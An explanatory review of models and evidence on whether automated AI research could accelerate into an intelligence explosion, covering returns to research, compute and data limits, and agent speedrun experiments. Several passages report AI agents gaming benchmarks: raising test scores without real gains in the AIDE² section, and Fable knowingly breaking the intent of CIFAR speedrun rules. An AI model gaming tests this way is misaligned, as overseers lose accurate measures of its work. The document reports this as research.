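More labour raises the growth rate. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. Past progress lowers the growth rate if *β* is positive, because the easy ideas have already been found. If *β* is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless labour increases.

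As long as people do the research, labour grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation would let a company add researchers by improving its software. Chan and colleagues assume that labour would then grow in proportion to efficiency. If an improvement halves the compute needed to run an AI system, the company can run twice as many on the same chips. If it reduces the compute needed for training, the company can train a more capable system instead. Chan and colleagues treat this gain in capability as a proportional increase in the number of researchers, though they call that assumption "potentially questionable".

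Each doubling of efficiency now doubles the labour too. The extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^*λ*, and the harder ideas divide it by 2^*β*. The net effect depends on the returns to research effort, *r* = *λ*/*β*. Growth speeds up if *r* is greater than 1, continues at a steady rate if *r* is exactly 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

Feedback alone isn't enough to sustain the acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* points out that AI improving AI is not the only positive feedback loop. If *r* were 0.5, each AI system would still help build the next, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

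### Ideas that become harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb compared research effort with results in fields such as computer chips, farming and drug development. They found that maintaining the same rate of progress takes more and more research. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end of their data, maintaining that rate took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

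That sounds like bad news for an intelligence explosion, but *r* can be well above 1 even when ideas are getting harder to find. An 18-fold increase in effort is about four doublings. Over the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. Twenty doublings of output for four of input gives an *r* of about 5. (Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which also pays for equipment, so this isn't directly comparable with an *r* for labour alone.)

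Chip research also has a feedback loop, since faster computers run better design software. This didn't lead to runaway progress because people did most of the work, so doubling the number of transistors fell far short of doubling the research effort. Chan and colleagues argue that AI research may differ in this respect, as AI systems replace people in a growing share of the tasks.

### Estimates of *r* for AI

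*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It measures research effort by the number of published papers and progress by existing estimates of efficiency. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 and are highest for language models.

The uncertainty is large. For language models, the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.2, so it only just excludes 1, the value for steady growth. The intervals for the other two fields both include 1, and one runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

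Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. Language models draw heavily on computer vision, for example, but papers on computer vision don't count as research on language models. Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, using OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency in language models rose about threefold. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort, these figures give an *r* of about 0.96.

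The two-thirds share comes from a guess at how OpenAI divides its research budget between computing and people. It matters even more to whether the acceleration lasts, because in a purely software-driven explosion labour grows but the stock of chips doesn't. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labour accounts for only a third of research effort, every estimate of *r* should be cut to a third of its value. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and OpenAI's 0.96 becomes 0.32. Progress would then slow even after full automation.

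The original estimates may be too high, because computing power grew quickly throughout the period and some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from more chips. They may also be too low, because most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools around the model. They may also fail to account for the quality of researchers, since one brilliant researcher can have an idea that any number of mediocre ones would not.

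Another limitation is that the estimates measure the computing needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on the computing needed to run one. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware. At those rates, a fixed budget would buy 100 times as many AI researchers after roughly eight months to two years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But nobody knows whether *r* is similar for training efficiency and running efficiency.

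### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. They average the central values for the three fields, which gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39.

Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before (1 ÷ 1.31). Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency.

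| Doubling | Length | Ends in month | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.3× |
| 3 | 2.6 months | 10.6 | 2.3× |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 14.1 | 3.9× |
| 7 | 27 days | 16.1 | 6.6× |
| 9 | 16 days | 17.3 | 11× |

After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. At ten times the starting pace, progress that originally took a year takes about five weeks.

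Most of the acceleration comes late. Nine doublings would have taken about 40 months at the old pace, so progress over the 17 months is only 2.3 times as fast on average. The last twelve months contain nearly three years of software progress at the old pace. If the calculation continued, efficiency would become infinite less than two months later, in month 19. The model is obviously wrong by then, and it may go wrong much earlier.

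The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- AI systems already do all of the research when the 17 months begin.
- Research labour grows in exact proportion to efficiency.
- *λ* and *β* keep their historical values, even though efficiency rises about 500-fold.
- Neither computing, data nor the length of training runs holds progress back.
- The first doubling takes as long as it does today.

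The last assumption is more cautious than it looks, because the calculation leaves out the immediate speedup that a much larger research workforce should bring. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. If expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's, they would amount to a workforce of about 20 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

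With *λ* at 1.40, though, a thousand times as much labour would make progress about 16,000 times as fast. The first doubling would then take 12 minutes, which is absurd because no serious experiment would finish in that time. Ho and Whitfill warn that economists developed this kind of model for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, and that it puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel.

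A *λ* of 1.40 is strange, because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Halving both *λ* and *β* would leave *r* unchanged but make the acceleration much slower.

| Case | *λ* | *β* | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% as long | 17 months |
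| Both values halved | 0.70 | 0.51 | 1.39 | 87% as long | 32 months |
| Steady growth | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1 | The same | Never |
| Ho and Whitfill's correction for computing | 0.47 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 146% as long | Never |

The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between *λ* and *β* determines how fast. The 17-month figure is therefore even less certain than *r*. The top and bottom rows use the same historical data and differ only in whether a fixed supply of chips slows research.

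### The strength of today's feedback

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the research. They follow a small improvement around the loop. Higher algorithmic efficiency makes models more capable, more capable models add research effort, and the extra effort raises efficiency again. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

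returns to research effort × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

The first number, *r*, gives the same condition as the sum *s* + *n* from the earlier discussion of narrow capabilities, but is easier to compare with data.

Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year and research effort, including computing for experiments, has roughly tripled too. They set the third number at 6.5. They define capability so that a 1% increase equals 0.01 points on the ECI, so 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points, and a full point takes about 15% more efficiency.

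We can check these values against the index. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Together with a threefold gain in efficiency, this should raise the best score by about 17 points a year, and the actual rise has been about 15.

There are almost no data on the second number, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be. With *r* at 1, a 15% rise in efficiency makes further improvements so much harder to find that maintaining the growth rate takes 15% more research effort. For progress to accelerate by itself, each ECI point must therefore add more than 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

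One estimate of the actual figure compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had since reported a fourfold productivity gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well short of 15%.

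Even 9% is probably too high, because the fourfold figure comes from a staff survey. By Redwood's formula, a true fourfold speed-up of researchers would raise research effort by only about 5% per point. The survey was also about Mythos Preview, which scores higher than Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's index, so the capability gain was probably more than 16 points.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If uplift went from 1 to 1.5 over the first eight points and from 1.5 to 4 over the next eight, the return would have risen from 5% to 12% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

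The latest survey doesn't settle this. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model claimed about twice the uplift that staff had reported with Mythos 5. That doubling exceeds 15% per point only if the internal model was fewer than about 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. If the gap was about 11 points, as it was between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 on the public index, uplift rose by only about 6% per point.

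The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year when post-training and other improvements are included. That would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a return of 9% would be enough. But with the same 6.5, tenfold gains should raise the ECI by about 25 points a year, much faster than it has risen, so the threefold figure fits the index better.

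### One formula, two answers

Chan and colleagues find that progress could become ten times as fast in a year and a half, while Cunningham and colleagues find that it isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration. These results are compatible because the calculations are about different situations, though both multiply *r* by the percentage increase in research effort from a 1% rise in efficiency.

Chan and colleagues assume that under full automation, research effort rises by the full 1%. Today, if each ECI point adds 9% to research effort, that effort rises by only about 0.56%. The table also shows what happens if we swap the two values of *r*.

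| Situation | *r* | Increase in research effort from 1% more efficiency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation (Chan and colleagues) | 1.39 | 1% | 1.39 |
| Today (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1 | 0.56% | 0.56 |
| Today, with the higher *r* | 1.39 | 0.56% | 0.78 |
| Full automation, with the lower *r* | 1 | 1% | 1 |

Today's feedback is too weak to sustain the acceleration with either value of *r*. More automation would strengthen it by raising the values in the third column. If research effort rose in proportion to AI's share of it, then with an *r* of 1.39, the product would pass 1 once that share reached 72%.

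The bottom row shows a disagreement between the papers. If *r* is 1, full automation would sustain progress at a constant rate without more people or chips, but would not accelerate it. Knowing when AI will be able to do all the research is therefore not enough to predict an explosion.

### Fast progress and self-sustaining progress

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but this does not establish that the feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration. If AI assistance doubles the pace once and later improvements only offset the growing difficulty of research, progress will stay at twice the old pace.

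Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes this difference with a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder the next improvement has become:

reproduction number = potential gain × share that survives ÷ increase in difficulty

The share of each gain that survives matters because a good idea may fail in testing, wait months for review or never reach the next model. Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 20%, but only half of that gain survives, and the next improvement becomes 15% harder. The reproduction number is 10 ÷ 15, or about 0.67, so the effect fades from one model to the next. If 90% of the gain survived, the number would be 1.2 and the effect would grow. A company could therefore raise the number above 1 by making better use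 of its existing agents' work.

In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress but doesn't change the reproduction number. Conversely, a company whose reproduction number has just passed 1 may at first accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice. The number may also fall back below 1 as research becomes harder, making the acceleration temporary.

Companies also learn from one another, so looking at each one separately can be misleading. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements through published papers, new hires or shared tools. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

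### An agent that rewrites its own code

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small version of the loop, tried at Weco AI, a company that develops research agents. The system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code, such as a program that trains a model, within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the first agent's code and tests the new version on a set of AI research tasks. It keeps a rewrite only if the new version scores higher on data that the inner agent can't see.

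The system ran by itself for eight days, proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The agent Weco's staff developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two other runs also improved their agents, but kept only two and four rewrites.

Some of the changes were sensible engineering. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, while the final agent switched between five strategies and tried a new approach when progress stalled. The final agent also stopped rereading its entire history at every step, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on some tasks and left more of the budget for the search. Another change repaired a faulty scoring script for one task, so a little of the rise in the score may come from that repair rather than from better research.

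The researchers therefore tested the agents on four other benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which had no counterpart in the original tasks. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four. It was also less likely to cheat. On a separate set of coding tasks, the share of cases where an agent raised its test score without a matching real gain fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

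This is good evidence that an AI system can improve the software around a model, but it falls well short of a self-sustaining acceleration. The models stayed the same throughout, with Gemini 3 Flash doing the research tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 writing the changes to the software. The agent in the outer loop also stayed the same, so the system improved its researcher but not the agent that was improving it. The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign that they were arriving faster.

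Srikanth and colleagues put an improved agent, from step 47, in charge of the rewriting. They ran it three times, for 50 steps each, and compared it with three runs led by the human-built agent. The average final score was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The improved agent reached its final level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs each are too few to rule out luck. This is the one test that bears directly on self-sustaining acceleration, and it did not clearly show that the improved agent was better at improving agents.

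Another experiment suggests that agents can run out of improvements quickly. Cunningham and other researchers at METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents' first improvements cost little, but progress had almost stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Improvements made by people cost about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly.

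### How large could an explosion be?

Even if *r* starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1 because software can't improve forever. The size of an explosion depends on how far progress gets before that happens. Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated this many times in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, starting from the point when AI can do all of the research. For each simulation, they drew three uncertain values from ranges they considered plausible: how much AI speeds up progress at the start, the value of *r*, and how far software is from its limits.

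Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a roughly 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a recent year's gains from better software and more computing combined, so a year of software progress alone counts for less. In Chan and colleagues' example, the twelve months up to month 17 contain nearly three years of software progress. That is only about two years by this measure if software accounts for two-thirds of all AI progress, as Redwood estimates.

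These probabilities mostly reflect judgements about the inputs, and the distance to the limits is especially hard to judge. Davidson and Houlden asked various people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, and had others review the guesses. In a later comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of the two accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than in the simulations, and that they should have given more weight to very dramatic explosions. A wider range would also include closer limits, which would make small explosions more likely too.

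### The loop through revenue and hardware

The calculations so far have held the supply of chips fixed, but better AI also helps companies get more chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops. AI can improve its own software, help design better chips, and help build and run the factories that make them.

Revenue also creates a feedback loop, because a more capable model earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next model more capable. Cunningham and colleagues note that this already happens inside individual companies, although investors expecting future returns still fund much of the spending. This loop can work even if AI does no research, since customers' money can pay for larger training runs.

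Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek worked out how such loops combine in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Several loops can sustain an acceleration together even if none could alone. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, three contributions have to add up to more than 1. Suppose the software loop contributes 0.56, as in the calculation for today, and revenue contributes another 0.2 through larger training runs and better data, and 0.3 through more computing for research. The total would be 1.06, so progress would accelerate. The 0.2 and 0.3 are invented, because nobody has measured those contributions well.

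More chips would also weaken the main objection to the estimates of *r*. Ho and Whitfill cut them to a third by assuming that labour grows while computing for experiments doesn't. If both grew, the reduction would be smaller.

The wider loops are much slower, however, because new chip factories and data centres take years to build. If a software explosion took 17 months, most of the new factories it paid for would open after it ended. The hardware loop matters more if the software loop is too weak to cause an explosion by itself, because the acceleration would then have to last long enough for the factories to open.

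## What could hold the acceleration back?

A shortage of computing power for experiments could stop AI research from accelerating by itself, but the main study of this limit reaches two opposite conclusions. There is stronger evidence that today's agents soon run out of improvements they can find on their own. If so, each new model would contribute a one-time jump, unless later models can find much more.

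### Computing for experiments

AI research needs labour to come up with ideas and computing power to test them. If AI provides almost unlimited labour but the number of chips stays the same, progress depends on how well the extra labour can make up for limited computing power. Labour and computing power are substitutes if one can largely replace the other, for example because careful thought makes many experiments unnecessary, and complements if each is nearly useless without the other, like bus drivers and buses.

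Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Inputs are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if below 1. The table shows how much research output grows when labour grows and computing doesn't, if the two matter equally at the start.

| Labour | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
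| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

In the *σ* = 0.5 column, no amount of labour can more than double output. Redwood's formula for the pace of research assumes *σ* = 1.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and each 1% fall in its relative price went with about 2.6% more computing per employee. This gives a *σ* of about 2.6, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes.

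Another estimate is based on the assumption that experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, because results from small models may not hold for big ones. Research then depends on how many near-full-size experiments a company can afford. Each unit of computing became cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments, *σ*, is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

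If *σ* is above 1, an explosion after full automation requires only that *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If *σ* is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping. Progress could then explode only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion too. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

The data are too limited to show which assumption is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the companies don't publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a serious problem because the assumption fixes the number of near-full-size experiments in advance, and their estimate depends on that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate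 for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of R&D computing and final training runs only 10%. A constant error in the ratio would matter little, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, both values of *σ* could be wrong.

The best reply to the computing objection is that AI may learn more from small experiments. If results from a model a thousandth of full size carry over to the full-size model, a company can run 1,000 experiments with the computing power of one full-size run. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) argues that how far this can go depends on whether good ideas follow patterns. If they do, a clever researcher can skip most of the tests; otherwise, someone has to test every idea and AI doesn't help.

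Agents also compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

A better algorithm may also need more chips before it becomes useful. According to a widely used estimate, algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 cut the computing needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computing it needed. Most improvements were worth less than a factor of 2. Together, the changes they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design. Including published estimates for untested improvements,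 the total was still under 100.

Most of the remaining gain depends on scale. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all of today's language models. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, its advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they demanded better performance. If that trend continued up to the large training runs of 2023, the advantage would be 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gains the researchers could account for. However, their largest model had only 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the 352-fold figure is a very long extrapolation.

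Estimates of *r* treat past gains in efficiency as the result of research, but much of the measured progress may have depended on growing training runs. Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1 using threefold gains a year. They report that Gundlach's figures imply gains of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale, which would reduce *r* to about 0.37. That is too pessimistic for a company with a large stock of chips, since it can already use algorithms that work best at large scale.

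Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with a simple formula:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is training computing, and min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two.

| | *A* = 50 | *A* = 100 | *A* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| *T* = 200 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |

With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing more. But if the company later doubles its computing, the extra improvement makes capability rise fourfold instead of twofold. Automated research could therefore build up a stock of algorithms that produces a jump in capability when new chips arrive.

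Cunningham and colleagues also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that work at large scale because they were looking for them. A company that expects more chips next year has little reason to perfect small training runs. If computing power stopped growing, researchers or their agents could turn to algorithms that make better use of a fixed amount.

The NanoGPT speedrun gives some evidence that a small fixed budget leaves a lot of room for improvement. In this public contest, people train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. METR (2026) reports that the record fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes in April 2026, with no increase in hardware. Much of the early gain came from importing known techniques, and some of the rest came from running the same calculations faster. The contest therefore doesn't refute Gundlach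 and colleagues, who counted calculations rather than training time.

### Data

In 2025, the researcher Beren Millidge argued that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If he is right, models improved largely because developers filtered training text better and paid for better examples, and even a million automated programmers could run short of data to train new models on.

His claim looks too strong for pre-training up to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues, who didn't test data themselves, cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in training efficiency. The researchers who made that comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. On a logarithmic scale, even a tenfold gain is less than a quarter of the 22,000-fold total. The claim may fit recent progress better, because companies now spend heavily on data for post-training,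 which these figures don't include.

Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. Reinforcement learning already gets around this in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. AI could also help design the practice tasks.

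Much of AI research suits this approach, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. The approach works less well for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. A lack of data therefore seems more likely to limit research judgement and skills outside computing than the ability to optimise code.

### Tasks that resist automation

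Agents still can't do some of the work that experienced researchers do. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which people can complete in hours or days. Judgement is another weakness. In Anthropic's test of choosing the next step, its models usually chose worse than the researcher when the researcher had chosen well.

Unreliable reporting also creates work for people. The forum post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes an attempt to beat the human speed record for training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the record, but Fable cut the time from 1.98 seconds to 1.828. It also broke the intent of the rules, sometimes knowingly, so people had to do a lot of regrading to determine how much of its improvement was real.

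Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold the work back. In the strictest case, described by Amdahl's law, research can go at most 5 times as fast if people have to do 20% of the original work, even if AI does the rest instantly. The limit is 10 times if people have to do 10%, and 100 times if they have to do 1%.

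A task that AI can't yet do holds research back less if AI will soon be able to do it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this in a model where better technology yields more AI research per chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share shrinks quickly enough, the limit those tasks place on the pace of research keeps rising and stays above the actual pace. Chan and colleagues cite similar results from a model in which AI also improves hardware, but add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

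### Growth spurts

AI research could accelerate for a while and then stall if agents improve only part of the process. Suppose training a model requires two calculations of 50 GPU-hours each, and agents make only the second more efficient. As with faster coding in the ten-week project, the unimproved part limits the overall gain. Making the second calculation ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 GPU-hours to 55, a 1.8-fold gain, and overall efficiency can at most double.

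Cunningham and colleagues write this as:

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

*A* is overall efficiency, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. If AI improves only *A*₂, its progress matters less and less. At the start of the example, a 1% improvement in *A*₂ raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the tenfold gain, it raises it by only 0.09%. (The gains match the *σ* = 0.5 column in the first table, because the two formulas are equivalent.)

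A temporary acceleration can still be large. If the part that AI improves takes 90% of the computing at the start, overall efficiency can rise almost tenfold before the other 10% becomes the limit. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its speed.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where testing is cheap, such as in running finished models more efficiently or improving the instructions and tools around them. New model designs should benefit less because they are expensive to test at full size. The acceleration would last longer if better models also began to help with new designs.

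### Agents that run out of improvements

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that can reach only the low apples on a tree. It picks them faster and more cheaply than a person, but it can't reach the others, however long it works. In their model, the share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is:

share left = *h* × e^(−*ax* − *py*) + (1 − *h*) × e^(−*py*)

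Here *h* is the share within the agents' reach, *x* and *y* are the amounts spent on agents and people, and *a* and *p* are how quickly each finds improvements. Only people can reduce the second term.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements and agents can find 40 of them. For each $1,000 spent on agents, they find half of the remaining improvements they are able to find. For each $1,000 spent on people, they find a tenth of all remaining improvements.

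| Spent | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| $2,000 | 30 | 19 |
| $4,000 | 37.5 | 34 |
| $5,000 | 39 | 41 |
| $20,000 | 40 | 88 |

For $1,000, the agents are twice as good as people, but with another $1,000 they find only 10 more improvements. The company does best if it uses agents first and then switches to people, who continue at the same percentage rate as before. A new model therefore brings a jump but no lasting acceleration, and the next jump has to wait for a better model that can get further.

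METR tested this idea with the NanoGPT experiment. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people make equal progress. In the table, that would be about $4,600. For the human cost, METR used the earlier figure of $2,500 per 1% gain in speed, which is based largely on two leading contributors' estimates of their hours. It let each of six models spend up to $10,000 over five days, starting from a record set in March 2026.

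GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which gives them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. People had put roughly $250,000 worth of labour into the contest. The contest's maintainer thought only 50 to 60% of these two agents' gains were worth keeping and described their changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the changes would work only for this contest's exact finishing line.

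The dollar values depend heavily on the estimated cost of human labour. If a 1% gain cost $10,000 in labour, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400, and if it cost $1,000, the horizon would be $120. The agents also spent 70 to 90% of their budgets on experiments, because METR gave them constant access to 32 GPUs. A thriftier set-up would lower the costs but probably wouldn't raise the speed at which the agents levelled off. The starting record included some improvements made by agents, so other agents may have already found some of the easy ones.

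The human effort needed for a 1% gain hardly changed while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so ideas were not getting noticeably harder to find over that stretch. This favours faster progress, but METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

The newest models may reach much higher. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The AI company Prime Intellect ran these models on another version of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time. The starting point was 3,290 steps, and the human record is 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports what share of that gap each model's best run closed.

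| Model | Steps | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |

Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap after a day and 82% after nearly nine days, so it didn't run out of improvements quickly. But it was catching up with people, which is easier than beating a record after others have already found the easy improvements. Prime Intellect also says that no run produced a fundamentally new method.

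Agents can set records too. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps in May, and one reached 2,930 after the pair had made about 10,000 runs. If the later contest used the same rules, people have since reached far lower step counts, as the apple-picking model predicts.

Self-sustaining acceleration is still possible under the model. If new AI models arrive often enough, the jumps they produce can combine into a faster overall pace. Cunningham and Shetty calculate that the process would become explosive if each doubling of agents' time horizon produced improvements that more than doubled the next generation's horizon. Whether that happens depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain. The model also leaves out agents that help people make harder improvements, and METR's experiment didn't test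 people and agents working together.

### Research in parallel

Automation could give a company millions of AI researchers, but they might duplicate much of each other's work. That would lower *λ*, the exponent on research labour in the basic model. A thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress about 32 times as fast if *λ* is 0.5, but only 8 times as fast if it is 0.3. Whitfill and Wu assume that *λ* can't be above 1, whereas Chan and colleagues set it at 1.40 in their calculation.

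Copies of one model could duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they learned from the same data and tend to have the same ideas. Cunningham and Shetty note that two agents can be worse than two people even when one agent is as good as one person. The historical estimates of *r* are based on the work of human researchers, so *r* could be lower for a workforce of copies.

A company can reduce the overlap between its agents' work by using different models or assigning each agent a different approach. It can also run fewer agents at higher speed, which helps when each experiment depends on the result of the last. None of these measures gives the company more chips to run experiments on.

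### Slowing, stopping and not knowing

Duplicated work, long training runs and deliberate pauses would probably slow an acceleration without preventing it. So would running out of easy improvements, as long as each new model can make improvements that the last one couldn't.

A shortage of computing power could stop a software-driven acceleration if experiments must get larger as training runs do, or if new algorithms work only with more chips. An essential task that AI never learns to do could also stop it. So could a lack of data, if the skills that research still needs can't be checked automatically.

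Even if limits on computing held back the acceleration, progress itself would continue. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which would keep raising those limits. That growth isn't guaranteed. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Nobody has measured which of these limits is tightest. There are no public figures for how much of AI companies' research spending goes to running agents, and no good estimate of how quickly the share of work that only people can do is shrinking. The value of *σ* is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

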